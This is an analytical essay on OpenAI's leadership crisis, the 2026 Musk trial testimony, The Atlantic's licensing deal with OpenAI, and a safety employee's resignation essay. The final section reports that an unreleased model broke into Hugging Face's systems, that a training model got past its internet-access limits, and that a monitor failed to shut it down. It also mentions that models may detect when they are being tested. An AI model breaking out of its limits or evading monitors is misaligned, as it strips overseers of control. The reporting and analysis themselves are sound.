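Musk's lawsuit, which accused Altman, Brockman, OpenAI and Microsoft of betraying the nonprofit's mission, put several of the same people under oath. The trial ran through April and May 2026 in Oakland. Musk's lawyers used testimony from Murati, Sutskever and Toner to attack Altman's credibility, according to Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026). OpenAI argued that Musk was trying to undermine a competitor to his own AI company, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*. That rivalry is a good reason to be wary of how his lawyers chose their material, though the witnesses were not Musk's employees and risked perjury if they lied.

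In video testimony, Murati said Altman had wrongly told her that OpenAI's legal team had cleared a new model to skip the internal safety board, Harrison Dupré (2026) reported for Futurism. When a lawyer asked whether Altman had been telling the truth, she answered "no". Toner testified that there was "no one single cause" and described a pattern involving Altman's honesty and his resistance to the board's oversight, according to Fortune (2026). Sutskever told the court that Altman's behavior did not help with "any grand goal", including building AGI safely, according to The Star's *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof of alleged Altman dishonesty* (2026).

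OpenAI's lawyer had already exposed serious weaknesses in Sutskever's case when she questioned him in October 2025. *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript* collects the released pages, which concern a 52-page memo on Altman that Sutskever wrote at the request of independent directors. Most or all of the memo's screenshots came from Murati. Sutskever had not spoken to Kwon about GPT-4 Turbo. He did not know whether the model had gone through the safety review, and realised in hindsight that he hadn't known whether Altman supported or opposed a review. He had also repeated a claim about Altman's departure from Y Combinator, the start-up incubator Altman once ran. Murati had passed the claim on from another executive, and it had not occurred to Sutskever to check it. One episode he called lying concerned conflicting things Altman had told him and a colleague about how the company would be run.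 Sutskever said he had since learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge", and that the board had rushed the process because it was inexperienced.

The board should have interviewed the people named in the memo before firing Altman on this evidence. Sutskever recalled no discussion among the directors about doing so. But Murati witnessed the GPT-4 Turbo conversation first-hand, and her testimony and Kwon's message make up for much of the weakness in the evidence on that point. They support the claim that Altman misinformed her, but don't establish whether the model skipped its review.

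Sutskever also had financial reasons to avoid harming OpenAI. He still owned a stake in the company and thought it was probably paying his legal fees. That makes his confirmation of the memo more credible, although he now runs a competing AI company.

*Ilya Sutskever Stands by His Role in Sam Altman's OpenAI Ouster* reports that Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, testified that the firing was "amateur city" and that he "never got clarity" about the alleged lack of candour. His complaint is reasonable, but the board could have had real grounds and explained them badly. The jury rejected Musk's suit in May, according to *Jury rejects Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman* (Tabios, 2026). The verdict does not settle whether the board had good reason to dismiss Altman, because the jury was deciding Musk's claims about OpenAI's change from its original mission.

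### Was it ideology or candour?

Hao and Warzel's description of OpenAI after ChatGPT holds up well, but their explanation of the firing needs more correction, starting with its timing. Sutskever testified that he had been considering Altman's removal for at least a year and had waited until most of the board was "not obviously friendly with Sam". ChatGPT had not yet been released a year before the firing. Sutskever may not remember the timing exactly, but it seems unlikely that the chatbot's success first turned him against Altman, though it may well have made matters worse.

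The two camps were also less distinct than the article suggested. Murati supplied most of the material for the memo, but she is hard to place with the people who feared catastrophe. She was chief technology officer while the company was releasing products quickly, and she was among the managers involved in refusing computer chips to the superalignment team. She then worked for Altman's return, and said in June 2026 that OpenAI would probably have fallen apart otherwise, according to the Chinese technology news site 凤凰网科技 (2026). Toner, however, testified that Murati had been waiting to see which side would win without realising that the outcome depended on her.

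Nearly all the staff signed the letter demanding Altman's return, so they did not split in half either. The letter is a poor measure of what they thought about safety, because some had money at stake and colleagues pressed people who hesitated. The investment firm Thrive had paused a deal that would let employees sell shares. But Sutskever had not expected employees to feel strongly either way about the firing, which would be surprising if he had been at the centre of a company-wide ideological war.

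Altman's lack of candour explains his firing better than the conflict over safety and commerce does. Toner and Sutskever both gave it as a reason, Murati's evidence supports it, and part of the case against him was ordinary managerial dishonesty that could worry any company's board. Shear's statement suggests that the directors would have accepted a good deal of commercial activity under someone they trusted. But the two causes are partly connected. This board's job was to put humanity's safety ahead of the company's survival, and it relied on Altman to tell it whether models had passed their safety reviews. Fear of what AI might do made inaccurate answers about those reviews much harder to forgive, and commercial pressure gave OpenAI more reason to rush them. For the same reason, OpenAI's claim that product safety was not a cause is too simple.

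Ideology had its clearest effect after the firing, when the directors had to decide how much damage to accept. Sutskever testified that when executives warned the board OpenAI would be destroyed without Altman, Toner replied that its destruction could be consistent with the company's mission. That weekend the directors discussed a merger in which Anthropic would take over OpenAI's leadership. Sutskever recalled that the other directors were much more supportive of the idea than he was, and that Toner was the most supportive. He was "very unhappy" about it, and by Monday he had signed the letter asking for Altman back.

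## How did the magazine cover OpenAI's commercial turn while doing business with it?

On 29 May 2024, six months after Altman got his job back, The Atlantic announced a content partnership with OpenAI. The magazine had spent a year and a half reporting on the company's growth into a business, and OpenAI would now be paying it. Beres published an unfriendly essay about the deal the same day. It is the fullest statement of his views on OpenAI.

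### What the two companies agreed

The Atlantic announced that ChatGPT and other OpenAI products would be able to draw on the magazine's articles, naming the source and linking to the full text. The Atlantic's product team would get privileged access to OpenAI's technology and test it on an experimental website called Atlantic Labs. The editorial staff would have no part in the site, and the magazine said it was not using AI to create its journalism.

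The announcement of the deal did not mention training, a serious omission because training was the use that had most angered writers. Nicholas Thompson, The Atlantic's chief executive, listed it first among the deal's terms when Nilay Patel interviewed him that summer for The Verge's *Why The Atlantic signed a deal with OpenAI*. Thompson said OpenAI could train its models on Atlantic stories for two years. He said The Atlantic would also get credits for using OpenAI's systems, a place in a search product that OpenAI had not yet launched, and a way to report faults.

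The rules on what OpenAI could display were narrower. Anna Bross, the magazine's head of communications, told Beres that OpenAI could not reproduce whole articles or long excerpts, or display more than its fair-use rights allowed. Fair use is the American doctrine that permits some uses of copyrighted work without permission. If Bross described the term correctly, the deal let OpenAI show little beyond what it could already have claimed a right to show. The magazine gained the promise of a credit and a link.

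Thompson would not tell Beres or Patel the price, but he told Patel that the money was material to The Atlantic's revenue in 2024 and 2025 and that nobody should count on it for 2026. The two-year agreement would have ended around May 2026, and it is unconfirmed whether the companies renewed it.

Patel objected that once OpenAI had trained a model on the archive, it could stop paying and keep the benefit. Thompson answered that OpenAI had agreed to destroy the data and trained each new model on entirely new data, so that "when it gets to GPT6" it would need another deal. OpenAI has since reached that generation of models. Whether it trained them on Atlantic articles under licence depends on when it trained them and whether the deal was renewed, and neither side is known to have announced a renewal. It is also hard for a publisher to check that OpenAI has destroyed the data, and a new model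 can be trained on text that an older one wrote.

### Thompson's case, and the union's anger

Thompson told Patel that technology companies "care about their interests, not your interests". He argued that AI was coming quickly whatever publishers did, and that it was more likely to turn out well for journalism if they took part. OpenAI had already copied publishers' work without paying, and The New York Times had sued over it. The Atlantic also considered suing but chose to negotiate, although Thompson said its owner, the billionaire Laurene Powell Jobs, would have supported a lawsuit if he had persuaded her that it was best for serious journalism.

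He also thought that the deal would help The Times in court. In fair use cases, American judges consider, among other things, how the use affects the market for the original work. A publisher can more easily show that it has lost a sale if others are selling the same kind of licence. The argument is sensible, but it depends on the price. A low price could become the going rate, and, as Thompson said, antitrust law prevents publishers from comparing offers and bargaining together.

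The case for the deal was weakest on how many readers it would bring. Thompson called a new source of traffic more important than the revenue, but OpenAI had not guaranteed any traffic. He expected that in three years all the AI search companies together would still send The Atlantic fewer readers than Google did in 2024.

Patel, whose employer, Vox Media, had announced its own OpenAI deal on the same day, said the unions at The Atlantic and Vox were angry. The Atlantic union's public statement complained particularly about how little management had told staff. Patel suggested that payment might settle the copyright dispute but not the moral one, because writers felt that OpenAI had taken their work and might use it to replace them. Thompson agreed. He had felt violated when he learned that his book about the Cold War was in the training data for Llama, Meta's AI model. But he thought a chief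 executive had to set that feeling aside and prepare for AI as one would for a hurricane. Patel objected that people had made the same mistake with social media, treating companies' decisions as weather. Thompson conceded that the hurricane might be the wrong comparison, because publishers did have some control at the start.

### "A Devil's Bargain With OpenAI"

In *A Devil's Bargain With OpenAI*, Beres wrote that publishers seemed to be making a deal with "the red guy with a pointy tail and two horns", and explained why. AI companies had trained their models on journalists' work without permission. The technology made it easier to spread convincing fakes, including sexual images of children. Several thousand people in journalism had lost their jobs in a year and a half. He also wrote that OpenAI itself had been unpredictable and ethically dubious, "seemingly casting caution aside in search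 of scale".

That last judgement is the closest Beres came to a verdict on the company's safety culture and its commercial turn. He did not argue for it at length, but readers would have known of recent examples, since Leike had left less than two weeks earlier, complaining about "shiny products". Beres hedged with "seemingly", which is fair for someone judging from outside. But he blamed the search for scale, which is close to Hao and Warzel's explanation of what had gone wrong at OpenAI.

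He then turned to what earlier technology companies had done to publishers. Anyone with an internet connection could now compete for an audience, so publishers had built their strategies around platforms that did not check whether stories were true. Social media rewarded provocative headlines, which led to clickbait, and Google's rankings led to pages written to rank well in search. Sometimes a platform paid for the content it wanted. In 2016, Facebook was paying BuzzFeed to use its new live-video service, and BuzzFeed's staff wrapped rubber bands around a watermelon until it exploded.

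BuzzFeed was valued at $1.7 billion that year. By the time Beres wrote, it was worth roughly $100 million, while Facebook's parent company, Meta, was worth about $1.2 trillion. Facebook had grown tired of its news partnerships and ended them.

The figures don't show that relying on Facebook ruined BuzzFeed. Online advertising was moving to Facebook and Google anyway, and the shift also hurt publishers that never made Facebook Live videos. The Atlantic was in a different position, with more than a million subscriptions that brought in most of its revenue. When Beres raised the comparison, Thompson replied that the trouble came to publishers that "bet their businesses" on Facebook Live, and that The Atlantic would publish the same stories as before. He later told Patel that the worst mistake of those years was letting a platform's preferences change the journalism.

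They differed more over what OpenAI's products might do to everyone else. Beres asked readers to imagine a chatbot that "falsely attributes made-up ideas to journalists", and wondered whether anyone would bother to check. Google's AI search summaries had just advised people to eat rocks and put glue on pizza. He also asked what it would mean for a journalism company to be complicit if AI destroyed the internet as people knew it. Bross answered that The Atlantic would have a direct line to OpenAI for reporting errors and that readers could follow the link to the source, but neither helps much when a reader believes a false quotation and the magazine never sees it.

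The worry about attribution was well founded at the time. Later in 2024, researchers at Columbia University's Tow Center for Digital Journalism asked ChatGPT's new search feature to identify the sources of 200 quotations, and it got 153 partly or wholly wrong. Models have improved greatly since then, so the result is a poor guide to how often they make such mistakes now.

Beres conceded that The Atlantic would get some money, that its articles might make the models more accurate, and that visitors would have to opt in to anything on Atlantic Labs. He thought that retrieval-augmented generation, in which a model looks up specific documents before it answers, might relieve the most immediate concerns about accuracy. He also said that Microsoft's Bing chatbot had become pretty good at citing its sources. He wrote that he was "no soothsayer" and that generative AI might turn out fine. But he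 ended by saying that the path forward might be a dead end, because language models guess at patterns and do not look up facts.

That ending is weaker than the rest of the essay. Beres had just described a technique that makes models look things up, which has since become common. His argument about dependence would hold even if the models were good. A chatbot that summarised Atlantic articles perfectly could do the magazine more harm than one that garbled them, because fewer people would have a reason to click.

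### Did the deal soften the coverage?

In a bracketed note in the middle of the essay, Beres told readers that the editorial team did not report to Thompson and that corporate partnerships had no influence on stories, "including this one". Thompson told Patel that he did not talk to the editors and that Jeffrey Goldberg, the editor-in-chief, decided how to cover the industry. Beres and Thompson both worked for the magazine, so the articles are better evidence of whether the partnerships influenced its coverage.

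The Atlantic published two critical pieces shortly before it announced the deal. In "OpenAI Just Gave Away the Entire Game", Warzel wrote about a ChatGPT voice that sounded like the actress Scarlett Johansson, who had turned down Altman's request to provide one. OpenAI said that it had hired someone else and had not meant to imitate her. Warzel took the episode as an example of how AI companies treated everyone, acting as though the technology was inevitable and other people's consent was a minor detail. Thompson's defence of the deal started from a similar assumption that the technology was inevitable. The other piece, published days before the announcement, was by Jessica Lessin, who runs the technology publication The Information. She argued that publishers were repeating old mistakes by taking the AI companies' money, and should have "the integrity to say no".

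The magazine continued to criticize OpenAI afterwards. "OpenAI Is Just Facebook Now" appeared in June 2024, as current and former employees were publicly complaining that AI companies discouraged them from raising safety concerns. It argued that OpenAI, once an unusual research laboratory, had fallen into the same pattern of scandal as Facebook. The comparison looked even stronger in early 2026, when OpenAI began testing advertisements in ChatGPT. Zoë Hitzig, a researcher at the company, resigned and wrote in The New York Times that it was repeating Facebook's mistakes.

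In October 2024, "It's Time to Stop Taking Sam Altman at His Word" argued that Altman's job was to keep people thinking about a marvellous future, and that people should judge AI by what it could already do. This was good advice about Altman's promises, as the superalignment team had found, but it was too dismissive of the technology. AI has advanced so fast that a reader who looked only at the products of 2024 would have been badly unprepared for 2026.

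"OpenAI Goes MAGA" followed in January 2025, after Altman joined President Trump at the White House to announce Stargate, a plan to spend up to $500 billion on data centres. The article presented OpenAI as courting the new administration for the political support it needed to expand. Later that year, in "OpenAI Can Stop Pretending", Matteo Wong argued that the company was very good at getting what it wanted, whether or not a nonprofit was nominally in charge.

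OpenAI's restructuring supports much, but not all, of Wong's argument. In December 2024 the company proposed ending its nonprofit's control and turning its for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation, which has to balance profit against a stated public purpose. Former employees and others objected, and the attorneys general of California and Delaware had the power to intervene. In May 2025 OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would stay in control, and it completed the restructuring in October. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, appoints the company's board and received about 26 percent of the shares, slightly less than Microsoft. The limit on investors' returns that Andersen had described is gone. OpenAI got what its investors needed most, ordinary shares that it could one day sell to the public, but it had to give up its plan to end the nonprofit's control.

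There is no sign that The Atlantic softened its tone toward its partner. In 2025 it published Hao's second account of the firing, and then started Reisner's AI Watchdog. That project is stronger evidence of the magazine's independence than another hostile headline about Altman would be, because it concerned training data, which is what The Atlantic had sold to OpenAI.

Still, this comparison covers only what the magazine published, and a business interest would mostly affect what it left out, such as an investigation that an editor turned down or a paragraph cut for unrecorded reasons. OpenAI also gave reporters more to criticise after May 2024, so coverage could have stayed harsh while becoming milder than the facts deserved. Writers embarrassed by the deal might equally have been harsher to show that they could be. A fairer test would compare The Atlantic with a similar magazine that had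 no deal, or draw on accounts from people who pitched stories there. Which of the later articles disclosed the partnership is also unconfirmed. All of them should have, however critical they were, because readers can't allow for an interest they don't know about.

### Robinson's resignation essay

On 3 October 2026 The Atlantic published "I Quit OpenAI Because Its Culture Is Broken", by David Robinson. The Express Tribune's *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’* (2026) reports that he had spent three and a half years at the company, had helped draft its Preparedness Framework, which sets out how it tests models for dangerous abilities, and had overseen the safety reports for 12 major launches. The essay ran in the magazine's technology section, judging by the link in Constantin (2026), *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards*, but Beres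 was on leave, so this isn't evidence that he was involved. The essay also adds little to the case for the magazine's independence, because the agreement with OpenAI had run out months before, unless the companies had renewed it.

Robinson criticized what OpenAI calls iterative deployment, in which it releases a system, looks for problems, and strengthens the safeguards in response. He argued that this method "guarantees periodic failures", and that the failures grow as the systems become more capable, as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026). In one recent example he gave, an unreleased OpenAI model broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, without anyone at OpenAI knowing. After OpenAI tightened its security, a model in training got around the limits on its internet access. The monitoring system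 alerted staff but failed to shut the model down automatically, as the Chinese technology publication ifanr (2026) recounted from the essay.

Robinson also cited Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who had joined OpenAI's board a few weeks earlier. Christiano saw a real near-term risk of irreversibly losing control of AI. Robinson reasoned that if Christiano was right, a company could not rely on learning from its mistakes, because it might not survive a mistake that serious.

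Robinson wanted AI companies to run like nuclear plants or busy airports, with several layers of protection and slow planning, so that one person's error could not lead to disaster. He had never met a colleague at OpenAI who had experience keeping aircraft or reactors safe. "AI companies don't know how – but other people do," he wrote. He also wanted a new science of alignment before anyone built much stronger models, because researchers can only roughly measure whether a system shares human values, and a model may be able to tell when it is being tested.

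The two proposals don't fit together perfectly. Engineers can put layers of protection around a reactor because they understand fairly well how it fails. They learned much of this from accidents, as the aviation industry did. Robinson himself says nobody understands AI models that well. Experts from other industries could not tell OpenAI whether a model was hiding its intentions, but they would certainly recognise an alarm that rings without shutting anything down, and OpenAI could fix that sort of fault without new science.

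OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, replied that the company was keeping its models from becoming more capable than it could safely manage, and that it paused training or held models back when necessary. He promised better security in testing, more work with outside evaluators and earlier detection of worrying behaviour. Constantin reported that OpenAI had that same week shelved the launch of a model that failed its safety tests, which gives some support to the claim about holding models back. The rest of the reply fits Robinson's description fairly well, since most of the improvements would fix weaknesses that had already caused trouble.

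On the forum Hacker News, where Robinson's essay drew 146 comments, most of the discussion questioned his motives, according to ifanr. People were tired of resignation letters from employees whose shares had already made them rich. One proposal was that anyone who leaves an AI company for reasons of conscience should disclose how much stock they hold and have sold. Others suspected the essay was a stunt to make OpenAI sound powerful before it sold shares to the public. Robinson acknowledged in the essay that he had hired a public-relations firm, but wrote that the decision to speak was his alone.

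Disclosure of shares would be a good rule, though it would probably tell readers less than the critics expected. Someone who still owns OpenAI stock loses money if the public comes to distrust the company, which makes their criticism more believable. A former shareholder can be frank without that risk, but as one of his defenders pointed out, that doesn't make the criticism false. Readers also don't have to trust him about the incidents he cited, because OpenAI itself had reported the failed shutdown. His honesty matters more for his account of daily life there, such as his claim that he and his colleagues were "so busy sprinting" that they seldom had time to consider big changes.

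Josh Marshall tried to assess Robinson as a witness in Talking Points Memo's *Oh Hey, More AI Stuff* (2026), after watching a long interview with him. Marshall, who distrusts both AI's promoters and those who predict catastrophe, noted that Robinson was not a programmer and had come from Washington policy. Robinson had joined OpenAI in 2023 sceptical of the catastrophic predictions and had left unable to rule them out. Marshall found this more persuasive than a warning from someone who had always believed in the danger. He also cautioned, reasonably, that a person can absorb a company's assumptions in three years there, and he thought he heard some of them in how Robinson talked about intelligence and "rogue" behaviour.
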